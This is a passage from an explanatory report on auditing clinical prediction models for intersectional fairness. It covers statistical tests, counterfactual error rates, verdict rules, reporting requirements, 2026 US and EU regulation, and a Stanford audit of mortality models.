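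Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose different tests for formally declaring a violation and for early warning. The test for formal declaration keeps false declarations to 5%. (They call this certification, but Cherian and Candès use the same word for confirming good performance.) The early-warning tests miss fewer real problems but raise more false alarms. With the paper's simulation settings, the more sensitive of the two early-warning tests raises a false alarm 12.6% of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance.

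An ordinary test that allowed as many false alarms as the early-warning statistic would be better at detecting gaps above the tolerance. Part of the early-warning statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which provides no information about how that group differs from others. If the true gap is two standard errors above the tolerance, the formulas of Tang and colleagues give the statistic a 74% chance of detecting it. A standard one-sided test with the same 12.6% false-alarm rate at the tolerance would detect it 80% of the time, and would raise fewer false alarms for groups well within the tolerance. An auditor who wants an early warning can use the standard test with a less strict significance level.

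### Synthetic patients

Another way to deal with small groups is to generate synthetic patients. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on the test set, used it to create extra records for each small group, and measured the prediction model's accuracy on those records. They compared these estimates with accuracy on a much larger set of real data. Averaged over three types of prediction model, the error in estimated accuracy for combined groups was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test data alone.

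The generator adds no new information about a small group. Like a regression, it fills in missing patterns from other groups, but its assumptions are harder to inspect. If a disease has different early signs in Native American women and the test set contains three sick Native American women, most of their synthetic counterparts will probably have the signs common in other patients. The prediction model would then appear to detect the disease in this group better than it does. The researchers warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real samples.

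The method that van Breugel and colleagues tested on small groups has an unproven advantage over simpler methods. They compared it with raw test data and model-based metrics, but basic shrinkage formulas were much more accurate than model-based metrics in Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes experiment.

Synthetic data, like duplicated records, can make the evidence look stronger than it is. An auditor who generated 3,000 sick patients from three real ones could calculate a 95% margin of error of only about ±0.02. To avoid this, the researchers train several generators and base their interval on how much the results differ. In their experiments, these intervals contained the true accuracy more often than bootstrap intervals did. But all the generators are trained on the same test set, so the differences between their results do not directly measure how different another sample of patients might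 have been. For now, synthetic patients are useful for deciding which groups to study further, but fairness findings should be based on data from real patients.

### Which method to use

| Question | Data needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Do the groups vary more than chance would explain? | At least about 10 patients with the outcome in each group | Double-corrected variance |
| Does this group's TPR differ from everyone else's? | At least 30 sick patients caught and 30 missed, both inside and outside the group | Wald test |
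| The same question for a smaller group | Fewer than 30 caught or missed | Bayesian interval, with the smallest difference it could detect |
| Is the gap larger than a set tolerance? | About 65 sick patients for an 80% chance of showing that a TPR of 0.60 is more than 0.05 below 0.80 | One-sided test against the tolerance |
| Which of many groups should we investigate? | Any size, although the test will rarely flag tiny groups | Benjamini–Hochberg |
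| Can we certify several groups at once? | Many hundreds of patients with the outcome, and no tiny groups | Simultaneous bounds |
| What is the best guess at a small group's rate? | About 25 patients or fewer | Structured regression or empirical Bayes, beside the raw counts |
| Is there a disparity that race and gender don't explain separately? | Enough sick patients for a separate estimate in every combination | Interaction test on unsmoothed rates |
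| Which of two models has fewer clear disparities? | The same groups and test patients for both models | Significant excess, listed by group |

A hospital that audits eight groups defined by race and gender could start with raw counts and an interval for each group, then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which groups to investigate. Smoothed estimates can go in a separate column. If a group is too small for the test to detect even a serious failure, the hospital needs data on more patients from that group.

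## Asking whether a gap reflects the model or the patients in each group

Even when a gap is too large to be due to chance, its cause is still unknown. Groups can differ in how ill the patients are, what other illnesses they have, how early they see a doctor and how doctors treat them. Any of these differences can change a group's error rates, even if the model works the same way for everyone.

### Comparing patients who are equally ill

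In this invented example, group A has more severe cases than group B, and severe cases are easier to detect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients with severe disease | 80% | 40% |
| Severe cases flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Mild cases flagged | 50% | 40% |
| TPR | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The gap in true positive rate (TPR) between groups A and B is 0.22. If group A had group B's mix of severity, its TPR would be 0.66 and the gap would be 0.06. If group B had group A's mix, its TPR would be 0.80 and the gap would be 0.02. The two adjusted gaps differ because the model's shortfall for group B is in mild cases, which make up more of group B's mix. An auditor should therefore report the TPR at each level of severity alongside any adjusted gap.

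Weighting of this kind is one way to make the adjusted comparisons that Pfohl and colleagues recommended in 2025. For a model that doesn't use group membership, controlling for patients' characteristics fully explains a gap only if patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group. Both the raw and adjusted comparisons can mislead if the test data leave out some patients in a biased way.

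Adjustment can also reveal a problem. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examined APACHE IV, a standard intensive care score, and attributed the difference in its accuracy between African American and White patients entirely to their different death rates. With death rates held equal, the score performed consistently worse for African American patients, and its predicted risks for them were badly miscalibrated.

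An auditor who doesn't know which characteristics matter can search for them. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) describe a decision tree that repeatedly splits patients where a model's performance differs most. They applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack. The splits consistently involved age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a grade of heart failure. A difference in performance across Killip classes suggests that severity is part of the explanation. The difference may still be harmful, since one group may arrive sicker because of worse access to care.

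### When treatment changes the recorded outcome

Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate within 30 days. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. In both groups, the model flags 160 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800, so its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is 0.10. Doctors treat 75% of flagged patients in group A and 25% in group B. They treat nobody else, and the treatment always works.

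| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 160 |
| Of these, treated and recovered | 120 | 40 |
| Recorded true positives | 40 | 120 |
| Recorded false negatives | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded false positives | 80 + 120 = 200 | 80 + 40 = 120 |
| Recorded TPR | 40/80 = 0.50 | 120/160 = 0.75 |
| Recorded FPR | 200/920 = 0.22 | 120/840 = 0.14 |

Each successful treatment turns a correct flag into a recorded false positive. An audit would find an equal opportunity difference of 0.25 in a model that works equally well for both groups. Treatment leaves only the selection rates unchanged, at 0.24 in each group. It can also hide a real gap. If the true TPR were 0.90 in group A and 0.75 in group B, the recorded TPR would be 0.69 in both.

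In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) found this distortion in over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. One of their models predicted the risk of another referral if nobody investigated the family. It seemed poorly calibrated by race when they compared its predictions with recorded outcomes, because investigations had lowered the risk and were more common in Black families' cases. After they corrected for the investigations, the model was well calibrated for both Black and White families.

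Equalizing recorded error rates can create a real disparity. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) simulated a model that identifies students who need a tutor and has equal recorded error rates for two groups. Tutors had previously reached 60% of the minority students who needed one and 40% of the majority students who did. If tutoring always worked, the model would identify 38% of the minority students who would fail without help, compared with 52% of such majority students.

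### Counterfactual error rates

The solution that Coston and colleagues proposed is to judge predictions against Y⁰, the outcome a patient would have had without treatment. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, extended this to combined groups. For a group a, the counterfactual false negative and false positive rates are:

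cFNR(a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

cFPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

Hospitals observe Y⁰ only for untreated patients, so each untreated patient must also represent similar patients who were treated. The method weights each untreated patient by 1/(1 − π), where π is the estimated probability of treatment given the patient's group, flag and clinical data.

In group A above, flagged patients have a π of 0.75 and a weight of 4, and unflagged patients have a weight of 1. The 40 recorded true positives count as 160 and the 40 missed patients still count as 40, so the cFNR is 40/200 = 0.20 and the TPR is 0.80 again. The model flagged 80 healthy patients, of whom 20 went untreated. Those 20 count as 80, so the cFPR is 80/800 = 0.10.

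The method needs three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** an untreated patient's recorded outcome is that patient's Y⁰, and treating one patient doesn't change another's outcome.
- **Positivity:** every patient had some chance of going untreated. If doctors treated every flagged patient in a group, no untreated flagged patients would be left to represent them.
- **Ignorability:** the data include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome.

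The last is the hardest to defend, because doctors notice things they don't record. Suppose they treated 140 of group A's 160 correctly flagged patients and 40 of its 80 wrongly flagged ones. That is still 75% of all flagged patients, so the weight is still 4, but only 20 correctly flagged patients remain untreated. The estimated TPR is then 80/120, or 0.67, instead of 0.80. The auditor could not detect this error from the data.

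### The COVID-19 model

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a model that a large health system in the American Midwest used during the pandemic. Doctors used its predictions of severe disease to help decide whether to transfer patients to a hospital reserved for COVID-19. The researchers evaluated the model on 3,519 patients, counting transfer as the treatment. They used a cutoff of 0.15, which flagged about a fifth of patients. They chose readmission or death within 30 days as the outcome, although the developers had designed the model to predict intensive care, ventilation or death.

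They compared six groups defined by two age bands and three racial categories (white, Black and other). Most of the disparity was between older and younger patients, with smaller racial differences within each age band. These estimates correct for transfers but not for severity, so some of the age gap may come from differences in how ill the patients were. Because some groups were small, the team could not calculate a confidence interval for the cFNR of younger Black patients, and the "other" category combined several groups, including Asian and American Indian patients.

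In a follow-up, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, rewrote the group's rate in terms of the overall rate:

cFNR(a) = overall cFNR × (group's share of missed patients) / (group's share of all patients with Y⁰ = 1)

If the overall rate is 0.30 and a group makes up 2% of patients who would have the outcome but 4% of those the model misses, its cFNR is 0.60. The method estimates these shares with regressions that use data from every group. It can also use records without predictions or outcomes to estimate how patients' characteristics relate to group membership.

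The researchers used this method to compare five racial and ethnic groups among 3,649 patients from the same health system. The interval for Black patients became much narrower, although the model had missed only 11 patients in that group. For the approximately 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method had estimated a cFNR of 1 with no interval. The new interval ran from 0 to 1, which covers every possible value. The extra records hardly helped because the procedure gave them a weight of only 0.004.

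The new method also assumes that group membership gives no further information about Y⁰ once the regressions account for the other recorded characteristics. It was robust to violations of this assumption in the researchers' simulations, but like other ways of borrowing information, it can hide a failure specific to one group.

### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps that appear after the auditor shuffles the group labels. In an intersectional audit, a label such as "Black woman" moves as a unit, while each patient's flag, outcome and clinical data stay the same. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, used 1,000 shuffles to calculate p-values for differences in TPR and FPR.

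Wastvedt and colleagues define a different quantity, the unfairness value or u-value. For a tolerance δ, it is the share of shuffles in which:

observed gap − shuffled gap > δ

A high u-value means that the observed gap usually exceeds the shuffled gaps by more than the tolerance. The null hypothesis is that the model is unfair, so a u-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the disparity is within the tolerance. Wastvedt and colleagues chose this null hypothesis to stop people from treating a non-significant p-value as proof of fairness.

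The next table shows approximate results for four groups with 45 sick patients each, an overall TPR of 0.65 and a tolerance of 0.10.

| Observed TPR gap | p-value | u-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | below 0.01 | 0.90 |

For max-min gaps, the u-value is much more lenient than a non-inferiority test, though the researchers describe the two as equivalent. In drug trials, a non-inferiority test checks whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a set margin. A shuffled gap can't be negative, so any observed gap of 0.10 or less gives a u-value of zero, even with very few patients. With two groups of 45 sick patients, a model with a true gap of 0.15 would pass about a third of the time. A safer rule is to require the upper confidence limit for the gap to be below the tolerance.

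In the COVID-19 study, the u-values were large for the average and the maximum gap between pairs of groups. The model passed on a third measure, the variance of those gaps, but that test would have been hard to fail because, at a tolerance of 0.10, the u-value is zero unless the gaps have a standard deviation above 0.32.

### FairLogue's near-zero u-values

FairLogue, the toolkit by Souligne and Subbian, has two counterfactual components. One translates the method of Wastvedt and colleagues from R into Python. The printed formula for the cFPR omits the weights, so it gives the error rate among untreated patients only. In group A above, that would be 20/740, or 0.03, instead of 0.10. The other, which Souligne and Subbian used for the glaucoma model, is for data with no treatment variable. It replaces recorded outcomes with modeled probabilities before calculating error rates.

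The observed TPR gap was 0.33, but with 200 shuffles and a tolerance of 0.10, the u-values for the average, maximum and variance of the gaps were near zero. Souligne and Subbian conclude that, given the patients' other characteristics, "all groups have the same likelihood to be correctly predicted."

The u-values do not support that conclusion. Souligne and Subbian interpret them as showing that the disparities were indistinguishable from chance, but failing to detect a difference does not show equality. Under the original definition, a low u-value is meant to be evidence that a disparity is within the tolerance, which allows a gap of 0.10.

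The u-values also don't match the observed gap. A maximum gap of 0.33 would give a u-value near zero only if almost every shuffle produced a gap of at least 0.23. If the four groups contained about 147 distinct surgery patients, as the cohort's surgery rate implies, only about one shuffle in five would do so. The u-value for the observed TPRs would then be about 0.8, and higher with more surgery patients. The published u-values must therefore be for a different, smaller gap.

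Replacing outcomes with modeled probabilities can shrink a gap in this way. In the example below, the outcome model doesn't use group membership, and the two groups have the same mix of other characteristics.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who had the outcome | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who had the outcome | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| TPR from recorded outcomes | 60/80 = 0.75 | 45/80 = 0.56 |
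| TPR from modeled probabilities | 52.5/80 = 0.66 | 52.5/80 = 0.66 |

The outcome model gives every flagged patient the pooled probability of 0.525 and every unflagged patient 0.275. This removes the real gap of 0.19, and shuffling the labels cannot restore it. Something similar may have happened in the glaucoma analysis.

In this example, 40% of each group had the outcome, so group membership and the outcome are unrelated even though the TPRs differ. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values approach zero when that association is weak, and that this does not indicate fairness. White women and White men in the glaucoma test set had surgery at nearly the same rate, yet their TPRs were 0.78 and 0.45, so the near-zero u-values don't justify dismissing the gap. Whether the gap could be due to chance depends on how many distinct surgery patients the test set contained.

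### Can race or gender be an intervention?

Kusner and colleagues gave "counterfactual fairness" another meaning. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* explains that, under their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. They imagine changing the patient's race or gender, whereas Coston and Wastvedt imagine changing the treatment.

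This approach is appealing because it concerns individuals and tries to separate causes from correlations. In their earlier paper, from 2019, Pfohl and colleagues applied it to models that predict hospital deaths and long stays. A neural network generated a version of each patient with a different value of the protected attribute, and the researchers trained the model to give both versions the same prediction if their outcomes matched. They acknowledged that the method depends on causal assumptions that nobody can test with hospital records alone.

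Critics doubt that the question has a clear answer. A Black woman's health record reflects her neighborhood, her income and how doctors have treated her, and it is unclear which of these should change in the imagined version. Wastvedt and colleagues avoid such counterfactuals because their assumptions are hard to justify for socially constructed characteristics. In their 2025 paper, Pfohl and colleagues attribute differences in patients' characteristics and outcomes to unmeasured factors that vary between groups, rather than treating group membership as a direct cause.

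Coston and colleagues also object that the answer could be harmful. In their example, a girl is likely to fail an exam because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A model that treated her as if she had always been male might deny her a tutor, although discrimination is the reason she needs one. The medical equivalent would be lowering a patient's predicted risk because the risk came from years of poor care.

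Souligne and Subbian call group membership the "hypothetical intervention" in their second component, but they concede that membership usually can't be changed and that u-values are not causal effects. Shuffling group labels doesn't require imagining a patient of another race, because each patient's blood pressure, diagnoses and flag stay the same.

A simpler check is to change only the race or gender field and rerun the model, which shows whether the model uses that field directly. A model without the field always passes, even if the other data it uses cause it to miss far more disease in Black women than in other groups.

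## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

After measuring a gap and looking for its cause, someone has to decide whether the model is acceptable. Many audits compare the gap with a fixed threshold and fail the model if the gap is larger.

### Fixed tolerances

The best-known fixed limit is the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Another common limit, a gap of 0.10, is a round number that researchers and software developers have adopted by habit rather than from legal guidelines.

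The four-fifths rule requires the ratio of selection rates to be at least 0.80, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* treats it as a maximum gap of 0.20, which is more lenient. Selection rates of 0.15 and 0.20 differ by only 0.05, but their ratio is 0.75, so they fail the original rule.

Neither limit depends on how many patients the auditor has. This table shows how a tolerance of 0.10 for the TPR gap works with two groups of equal size:

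| Sick patients in each group | Chance of failing a model with a TPR of 0.80 in both groups | Chance of passing a model with TPRs of 0.80 and 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49% | 43% |
| 45 | 24% | 57% |
| 2,000 | almost 0% | 93% |

In the smallest groups, a fair model fails the audit about half the time. In the largest, the second model nearly always passes, even though its sensitivity is 0.72 for one group rather than 0.80. That gap of 0.08 is about six standard errors from zero, so the auditor can be sure that the model is worse for that group. It means 160 extra missed cases among 2,000 sick patients. The model would also pass the four-fifths rule, because 0.72/0.80 is 0.90.

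Combining attributes makes false alarms more common. In the earlier example, with a fair model and four groups of 45 sick patients, the max-min gap exceeds 0.10 in about three audits out of four. Ratios are even less stable when flags are rare. If a model flags 5% of patients in each of two groups and the auditor samples 100 from each, the sampled flag rates violate the four-fifths rule about 70% of the time.

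The agencies that issued the rule allowed for both problems. Under their guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers. Auditors who borrow the 80% figure often leave out these qualifications.

A tolerance is still useful for stating how large a gap would matter, provided the auditor derives it from the harm the gap would cause. If a clinic sees 500 sick patients from a group each year, lowering the group's TPR by 0.10 means 50 more missed cases. The auditor should then compare the gap's whole confidence interval with the tolerance, not just the estimate.

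### Presuming a model adequate or inadequate

Himmelreich and colleagues propose checking whether a model is good enough for each group, instead of whether it is equally good for all of them. They set one required rate, c, for every group and describe two tests. The "optimist's" test presumes that the model is adequate and rejects it only if, for some group:

m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) < c

The "pessimist's" test presumes that the model is inadequate and accepts it only if, for every group:

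m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) > c

They use accuracy for m, but the formulas also work for TPRs, with n as the number of sick patients in the group. For a required TPR of 0.70, the cutoffs are:

| Sick patients in the group | Optimist's test rejects the model if it catches | Pessimist's test accepts the model if it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 675 or fewer (0.68) | 724 or more (0.72) |
| 50 | 29 or fewer (0.58) | 40 or more (0.80) |
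| 20 | 10 or fewer (0.50) | 17 or more (0.85) |
| 5 | 1 or none (0.20) | all 5 (1.00) |

With 1,000 sick patients, the two tests give different verdicts only when the observed TPR is very close to the requirement. With 50, they give different verdicts for any observed TPR from 0.60 to 0.78. Both tests are often wrong in a group that small. A model with a true TPR of 0.60 passes the optimist's test 56% of the time, and one with a true TPR of 0.80 fails the pessimist's test 42% of the time.

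The bottom right cell shows a flaw in the formulas. Like the Wald interval, they give zero uncertainty when the model detects every sick patient, so the pessimist's test would accept a model based on a single sick patient. An exact binomial test avoids this problem and cannot accept a model for a group with fewer than nine sick patients.

An auditor who uses the optimist's test on many groups needs to correct for multiple testing, or they will eventually reject a good model by chance. The pessimist's test needs no correction because an inadequate model would have to pass in every group, including the one where it performs badly. However, good models often fail the pessimist's test. With eight groups of 50 sick patients each, a model with a true TPR of 0.80 in every group has about a 1% chance of passing, compared with 93% if the true TPR is 0.90.

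### Which presumption suits which use

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may suit riskier uses, but they don't work through clinical cases. The consequences for a patient whom the model misses matter most.

Suppose a hospital wants a sepsis alert to replace nurses' routine checks. If the alert misses a patient, there may be nobody else checking. The hospital should presume that the model is inadequate, and the developer, who can collect data from many hospitals, should have to show otherwise.

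It is reasonable to presume that a model is adequate if it only adds reminders to usual care, as long as false alarms do little harm and doctors don't start treating the absence of a reminder as reassurance. A patient whom the model misses still gets the care that everyone received before, while delaying the model for long would deny the reminders to everyone, including patients in small groups.

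The optimist's test also suits routine monitoring of a model that has already passed the stricter test, because a hospital can't withdraw a working model every time a group has few sick patients in one quarter. But if the model never passed the stricter test, passing the optimist's test may only mean that the hospital has little data.

Neither presumption works well for very small groups. In a group with two sick patients, the model could miss both and still pass an exact version of the optimist's test. The pessimist's test requires more evidence than such a group can provide, however good the model is. A hospital with five sick Native American women could pool data with other hospitals and keep using its usual checks alongside the model for these patients until it has enough data. Refusing to use the model for them at all would be a poor default, since they might lose a benefit just because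 their group is small.

The presumption also affects whether anyone wants more data. Suppose the required TPR is 0.70. A model that catches 6 of 10 sick patients in a group passes the optimist's test, but it fails if the hospital gathers more data and finds that it catches 60 of 100. Under the pessimist's test, a model that catches 8 of 10 fails and one that catches 80 of 100 passes, so collecting more data helps the developer of a good model.

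Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test could encourage people to "look the other way". They checked this on 18 public data sets by training models on increasing amounts of data from the group with the lowest score. The scores from both tests tended to rise, which they take as a sign that the incentive is not a problem in practice. This is weak reassurance for a hospital, because their extra data improved the models, whereas a hospital that audits a purchased model adds only test patients. They also measured accuracy on everyone in the group, including people in the training data.

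### Three possible verdicts

An audit needs a third verdict besides "pass" and "fail" for groups with too few patients to judge. It can assign all three using a confidence interval and a tolerance. In this example, the model identifies 8,000 of 10,000 sick patients outside the group, and the tolerance is 0.10. The intervals use Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates.

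| Caught in the group | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.11 | Gap shown |
| 395 of 500 | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.02 | Important gap ruled out |
| 7 of 10 | −0.10 | −0.40 to 0.09 | Not enough data |
| 750 of 1,000 | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Gap shown, but an important one ruled out |

An interval shows a gap if it excludes zero, and rules out an important gap if it lies wholly inside the tolerance, here −0.10 to 0.10. The interval in the last row meets both conditions, which often happens in very large audits.

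Testing the gap against zero would return "no significant difference" for both the second and third groups. But the model could be missing 60% of sick patients in the third group, so the hospital needs to investigate further.

If the TPR is 0.80 everywhere, a group needs about 85 sick patients to rule out an important gap, even when the observed gap is exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of ruling one out, it needs about 170, which means 3,400 patients in the group at a base rate of 5%. The right verdict for many combined groups will therefore be "not enough data," and a hospital should decide in advance what it will do about them.

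### Equal performance or adequate performance

Consider two models and a required TPR of 0.70.

| | Black women | White men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

An auditor who required a gap below 0.10 would reject model A and approve model B, although model A detects more disease in both groups. Both models meet the required minimum of 0.70. Nobody can meet a required minimum by making the model worse for the better-served group. A minimum is also equally strict for small and large groups, unlike a size-weighted gap.

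The drawback is that very unequal models can pass. With TPRs of 0.71 for Black women and 0.98 for White men, a model would miss 29 of every 100 sick Black women and 2 of every 100 sick White men. Himmelreich and colleagues note that their approach treats fairness as everyone having enough rather than everyone having the same. Many people would still call this model unfair, particularly if an easy fix could raise the lower TPR.

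A poorly chosen minimum can also make the standard meaningless. If doctors already catch 75% of cases without the model, a minimum TPR of 0.70 is too low for a model that will replace them. A minimum TPR also needs a maximum FPR, because a model that flags everybody has a TPR of 1.00.

A sensible audit first checks whether the model meets the minimum standard for each group, then compares the groups. The hospital should not rely on the model for any group in which it falls below the minimum. Where the model meets the minimum but a gap remains between groups, the hospital should investigate the gap and look for repairs that help the worse-served group without harming the others.

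### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to recompute every gap and disagree with the verdict. The report therefore needs:

- the numbers of patients with and without the outcome in each combined group, and how many of each the model flagged
- selection rates, TPRs and FPRs with confidence intervals, and the method used for the intervals
- the decision threshold, and the results at any other thresholds the auditors tried
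- the tolerance, the required rates and the presumption, with a reason for each
- a verdict for every group, including those with not enough data
- the groups that the auditors excluded or merged, with their sizes and the reasons
- every measure and grouping that the auditors tried, including those that showed no problem
- the version of the model and the dates of the patient records
- any counts that the auditors withheld for privacy, and who can see the full table

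The list of measures tried matters because an auditor can often find one that passes. In the first example of four groups, the demographic parity difference of 0.02 passes, but the equal opportunity difference was 0.20.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) would also have the report name the people who chose the outcome and list the alternatives they considered and any proxies they used. This would help readers judge a gap of zero, since a model can predict the wrong outcome equally well for every group.

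Privacy rules may forbid publishing small counts, and hiding a single cell often doesn't conceal its value. If a report lists 52 sick Black patients and 45 sick Black women, anyone can subtract to get the seven sick Black men. A TPR of 0.714 for those men would reveal that the model flagged five of them. Auditors can hide a second cell, publish ranges such as "fewer than 20" and leave out exact rates for the smallest groups. The hospital committee that decides whether to use the model should still see the full table.

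### What guidelines and laws required in late 2026

None of the main US or EU rules for clinical models requires error rates for intersectional groups. TRIPOD+AI (2024), the reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends performance figures with confidence intervals for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. Researchers can comply by reporting results for race and sex separately.

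In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these tools include triage flowcharts as well as software. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This search may miss a model with no race field, although the general ban still applies to it.

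The general ban also covers discrimination based on a combination of these characteristics, which the court in *DeGraffenreid* refused to consider. But the ban sets no statistical test and doesn't require hospitals to calculate error rates for any group. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force.

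A separate change may make audit findings less useful as legal evidence. HHS has eliminated disparate impact as a way to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Under that doctrine, a neutral practice could be unlawful because it harmed one racial group more than others. A gap in error rates is evidence of unequal effects but little evidence of intent. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its protection against racial discrimination, so it is uncertain whether HHS would now act on a gap alone.

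Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended population, known risks and validation. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the disclosures cover demographic validation. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized a rule that ends both this requirement and a duty to manage the tools' risks, effective December 28.

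ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. That objection is strong, because those teams would commission an audit. They will now have to obtain the information in the cards by contract. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (2026) offers sample contract clauses and a checklist for equity audits before purchase. A hospital that wants an intersectional audit should make sure the contract requires counts for combined groups.

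The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers of AI devices analyze performance in demographic subgroups, but FDA guidance is not binding. Many tools built into health records fall outside device review. Nonalgorithmic points out that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard for those tools.

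The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, to state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. It does not specify combined groups. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some organizations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups affected. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the Act only encourages these organizations to involve those groups and does not uniformly require it.

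New York City law requires bias audits of some automated hiring and other employment tools, and auditors must compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. They may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report its size and rate. The city sets no pass mark. A hospital could copy this format, but it would have to add true positive rates and false positive rates to detect differences in missed disease and false alarms.

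## What clinical audits have found and which repairs helped

Most published studies of clinical models don't analyze intersectional groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, found intersectional analyses in 22% of its 87 records. All 87 named the protected attributes they had analyzed, so the share is probably lower among clinical models in general. Only 44% of the records gave any measure of uncertainty for subgroup results, and 36% reported the decision threshold and how the researchers chose it. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness metric.

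### The Stanford audit

In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford Health Care audited two models that predict death within about a year. Doctors use these predictions to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, a large vendor of health record software, and Stanford built the other.

The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. A "no" counted as a positive outcome, so the audit measured agreement with clinicians, not accuracy in predicting deaths.

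| Setting and model | Records | Positive outcomes | Flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 68 | 30 | 0.37 |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 105 | 32 | 0.27 |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 79 | 85 | 0.89 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 133 | 34 | 0.20 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 99 | 85 | 0.69 |

The audit found no differences in performance by sex. On the cancer wards, however, 22 Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other" had a positive outcome, and the Epic model flagged only two of the nine women and none of the 13 men. The team presented this as a failure that separate checks by sex and by race would have missed.

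The evidence is suggestive but weak. If the model had caught these men at its overall rate of 0.27, it would still have missed all 13 about 2% of the time, and the team checked many groups, which makes a chance finding more likely. The counts also don't show that the problem was specific to men, because both flagged patients would be women about 16% of the time even if sex made no difference. The team used bootstrap intervals, which fail when a model flags nobody in a group, and counted repeat hospital stays by one patient as separate records. "Other" was also the least reliable race label in the Michigan survey of parents.

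*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* avoided small counts by comparing a model with physicians only in groups that had at least 2,000 emergency visits. Nineteen combinations of age, sex, race and ethnicity met this threshold, which makes the estimates more stable but excludes the rarest combinations.

The Stanford audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of the three settings, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analyzing the data took 48 of those hours, and the clinicians' answers took nine. The team estimated that a repeat would take about 75 hours. On the hospital wards, about a quarter of the clinicians' answers had no matching prediction or patient record for the Epic model, and nearly half had none for the Stanford model. All ten decision makers who saw the results said that subgroup performance would affect whether they used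 a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

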